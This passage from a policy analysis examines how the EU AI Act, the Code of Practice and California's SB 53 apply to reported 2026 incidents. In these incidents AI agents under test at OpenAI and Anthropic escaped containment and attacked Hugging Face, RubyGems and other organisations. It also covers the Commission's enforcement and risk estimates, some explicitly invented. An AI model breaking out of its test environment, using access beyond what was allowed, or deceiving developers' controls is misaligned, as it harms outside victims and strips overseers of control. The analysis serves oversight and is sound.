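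California's SB 53 does not exempt testing, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and internal use as well as its deployment. It excludes most of these events because it requires much greater harm. No published account of the attacks describes harm close to the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, so none of them was a catastrophe under the law.

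Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", but only a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls could apply here, since the other three require actual harm. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not cover the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is less clear, because a court might decide that a model's escape does not in itself amount to deception.

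| Event | AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Arguably a serious incident, if the Act covers the test | Probably reportable within five days | Reportable only if deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Claude's access to three organisations | Same doubts, with less damage known | Reportable if the breach was serious | Probably not reportable |
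| RubyGems | Doubtful | At least a near miss | Probably not reportable |
| German-language website | Probably not a serious incident | Perhaps a near miss | Probably not reportable |

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework may matter more here than its reporting rules. A large developer that had promised in its framework to isolate its models during tests, and then failed to, could have violated the law without causing a reportable incident. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

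### How new evidence enters the AI Act

The AI Act gives the Commission several ways to learn about and act on dangers discovered after the law was written. Incident reports are the simplest, but they depend on developers. Article 68 adds a scientific panel, independent of the developers, to advise the AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that an unclassified model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. It does not oblige the Commission to act, but it lets scientists start the process without waiting for a developer's report. The requirement that a risk be "concrete identifiable" makes the alert unsuitable for ignorance in Stirling's sense,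 because a scientist could not use it merely because they think a new kind of model might bring surprises.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and other information from a developer. The Commission needs a reason connected with checking compliance, but it doesn't need evidence of danger. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

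The AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Only this step gives the Commission evidence that does not come through the developer, although the model may detect that it is being tested as easily as it would in anyone else's evaluation.

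Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer mitigate a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the text allows these stronger requests whenever they are necessary and appropriate, without requiring serious concern. A court would probably read in a comparable condition, because EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate.

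The Commission therefore needs more evidence for steps that place a greater burden on the developer. It needs very little to ask a question, but a good deal to require a change to a product. This solves part of the evidence dilemma, because the Commission can begin while it still knows little. Moving through the steps also takes time, because each one can require a deadline, a reply and a consultation with the member states.

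Changing the Act itself would be the slowest route. The Act as adopted in 2024 schedules its first general evaluation for August 2029, with another every four years. The Commission can amend some details sooner, including the compute threshold, but not the exclusion for testing or the definition of a serious incident. Küsters suggests clarifying the reporting duty through the Code of Practice or Commission guidance instead. That would be much faster, though guidance does not bind courts.

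### What the Commission has done since August

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, officials said on 31 July, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and it first used them that month to send requests for information to leading developers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

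The Commission sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It asked how they protect their models against theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also sent them guidance on how to organise an outside evaluation. Other companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

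These questions were mostly about general practice. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission turned to the incidents themselves in the autumn, after judging the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient. Bloomberg dates this to October. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports further questions on 6 November, so there may have been two rounds.

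The scientific panel contributed to these questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel has thus influenced enforcement through ordinary advice, and neither it nor the Commission has announced a qualified alert.

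Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission asked the November questions because it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a more basic problem than a vague definition. A deadline of five days after discovery has no effect if the developer never discovers the incident, and a stricter deadline would not help. A duty to monitor agents during tests would help, but the exclusion for testing makes it uncertain whether the Act contains one.

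In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A large fine would cause political problems, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

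Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the AI Office has few staff for its task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If the whole safety team worked on the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, it would have fewer than four people for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could reveal incidents that the developers have missed or concealed.

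### What the incidents prove

People who had worried about loss of control can reasonably treat the summer of 2026 as confirmation. They had predicted that capable models might pursue a goal in ways their developers had not authorised, outside their assigned systems, and this happened at two leading companies within a few months. Under *Pfizer*, an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, but a regulator that wanted stricter rules for isolating models during tests could now point to actual victims.

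Sceptics can reply that nothing catastrophic happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so the attack is weaker evidence of how models behave on everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. In Anthropic's tests, the models were connected to the internet because of a configuration error, which a company can fix without solving any deep problem in AI. Hugging Face also noticed and contained the attack, although the company did not know whose agents were responsible.

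Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents, according to Hardwareluxx, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about one in 226,000 to one in 16,000. They were probably not independent, because one configuration error can affect many runs. Even at a rate of one in 47,000, a company that made a million runs a year would expect about 21 incidents.

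This is the frequency of a small intrusion, and multiplying it by any number of runs does not give the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose such a catastrophe requires three things in the same year: agents escape into outside systems, they reach something vital such as a power grid, and nobody stops them in time. The following figures are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

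| Step | Experts' range before the incidents | Experts' range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape into outside systems | 1% to 100% | About 100% |
| They reach something vital | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Nobody stops them in time | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Catastrophe within the year | 0.0001% to 1% | 0.01% to 1% |

The incidents raise the bottom of the range a hundredfold and leave the top where it was, because experts who had thought escapes very unlikely have to change their minds, while those who had always expected them learn almost nothing. The new range matches the one in the first section's example. It still includes the break-even probability of 0.2%, so the incidents would not settle whether to adopt the rule in that example. A regulator under the benzene test would find it as hard as before to show that the risk was probably significant.

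The incidents also provide some evidence about the other two steps, but it is mixed. Hugging Face contained the attack, which suggests that defenders can stop agents of this generation. But it took outside researchers to reveal the RubyGems case, which suggests that developers might not notice in time. The known cases are only those that somebody detected and disclosed, so they do not show how many others there were.

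Another limit is that regulators learn most from dangers that first appear in a small, visible form. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the risks now lie mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons could become a challenge later. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, warned in Soares's article against ignoring other dangers just because no "warning shot" has occurred. Her warning is most convincing for biological weapons. Agents can break into one company and do limited damage, but the first successful release of an engineered pathogen might be catastrophic. Incident reports will not give early evidence of that risk, so regulators will have to rely on model evaluations and uplift trials, even though both have left doubts so far.
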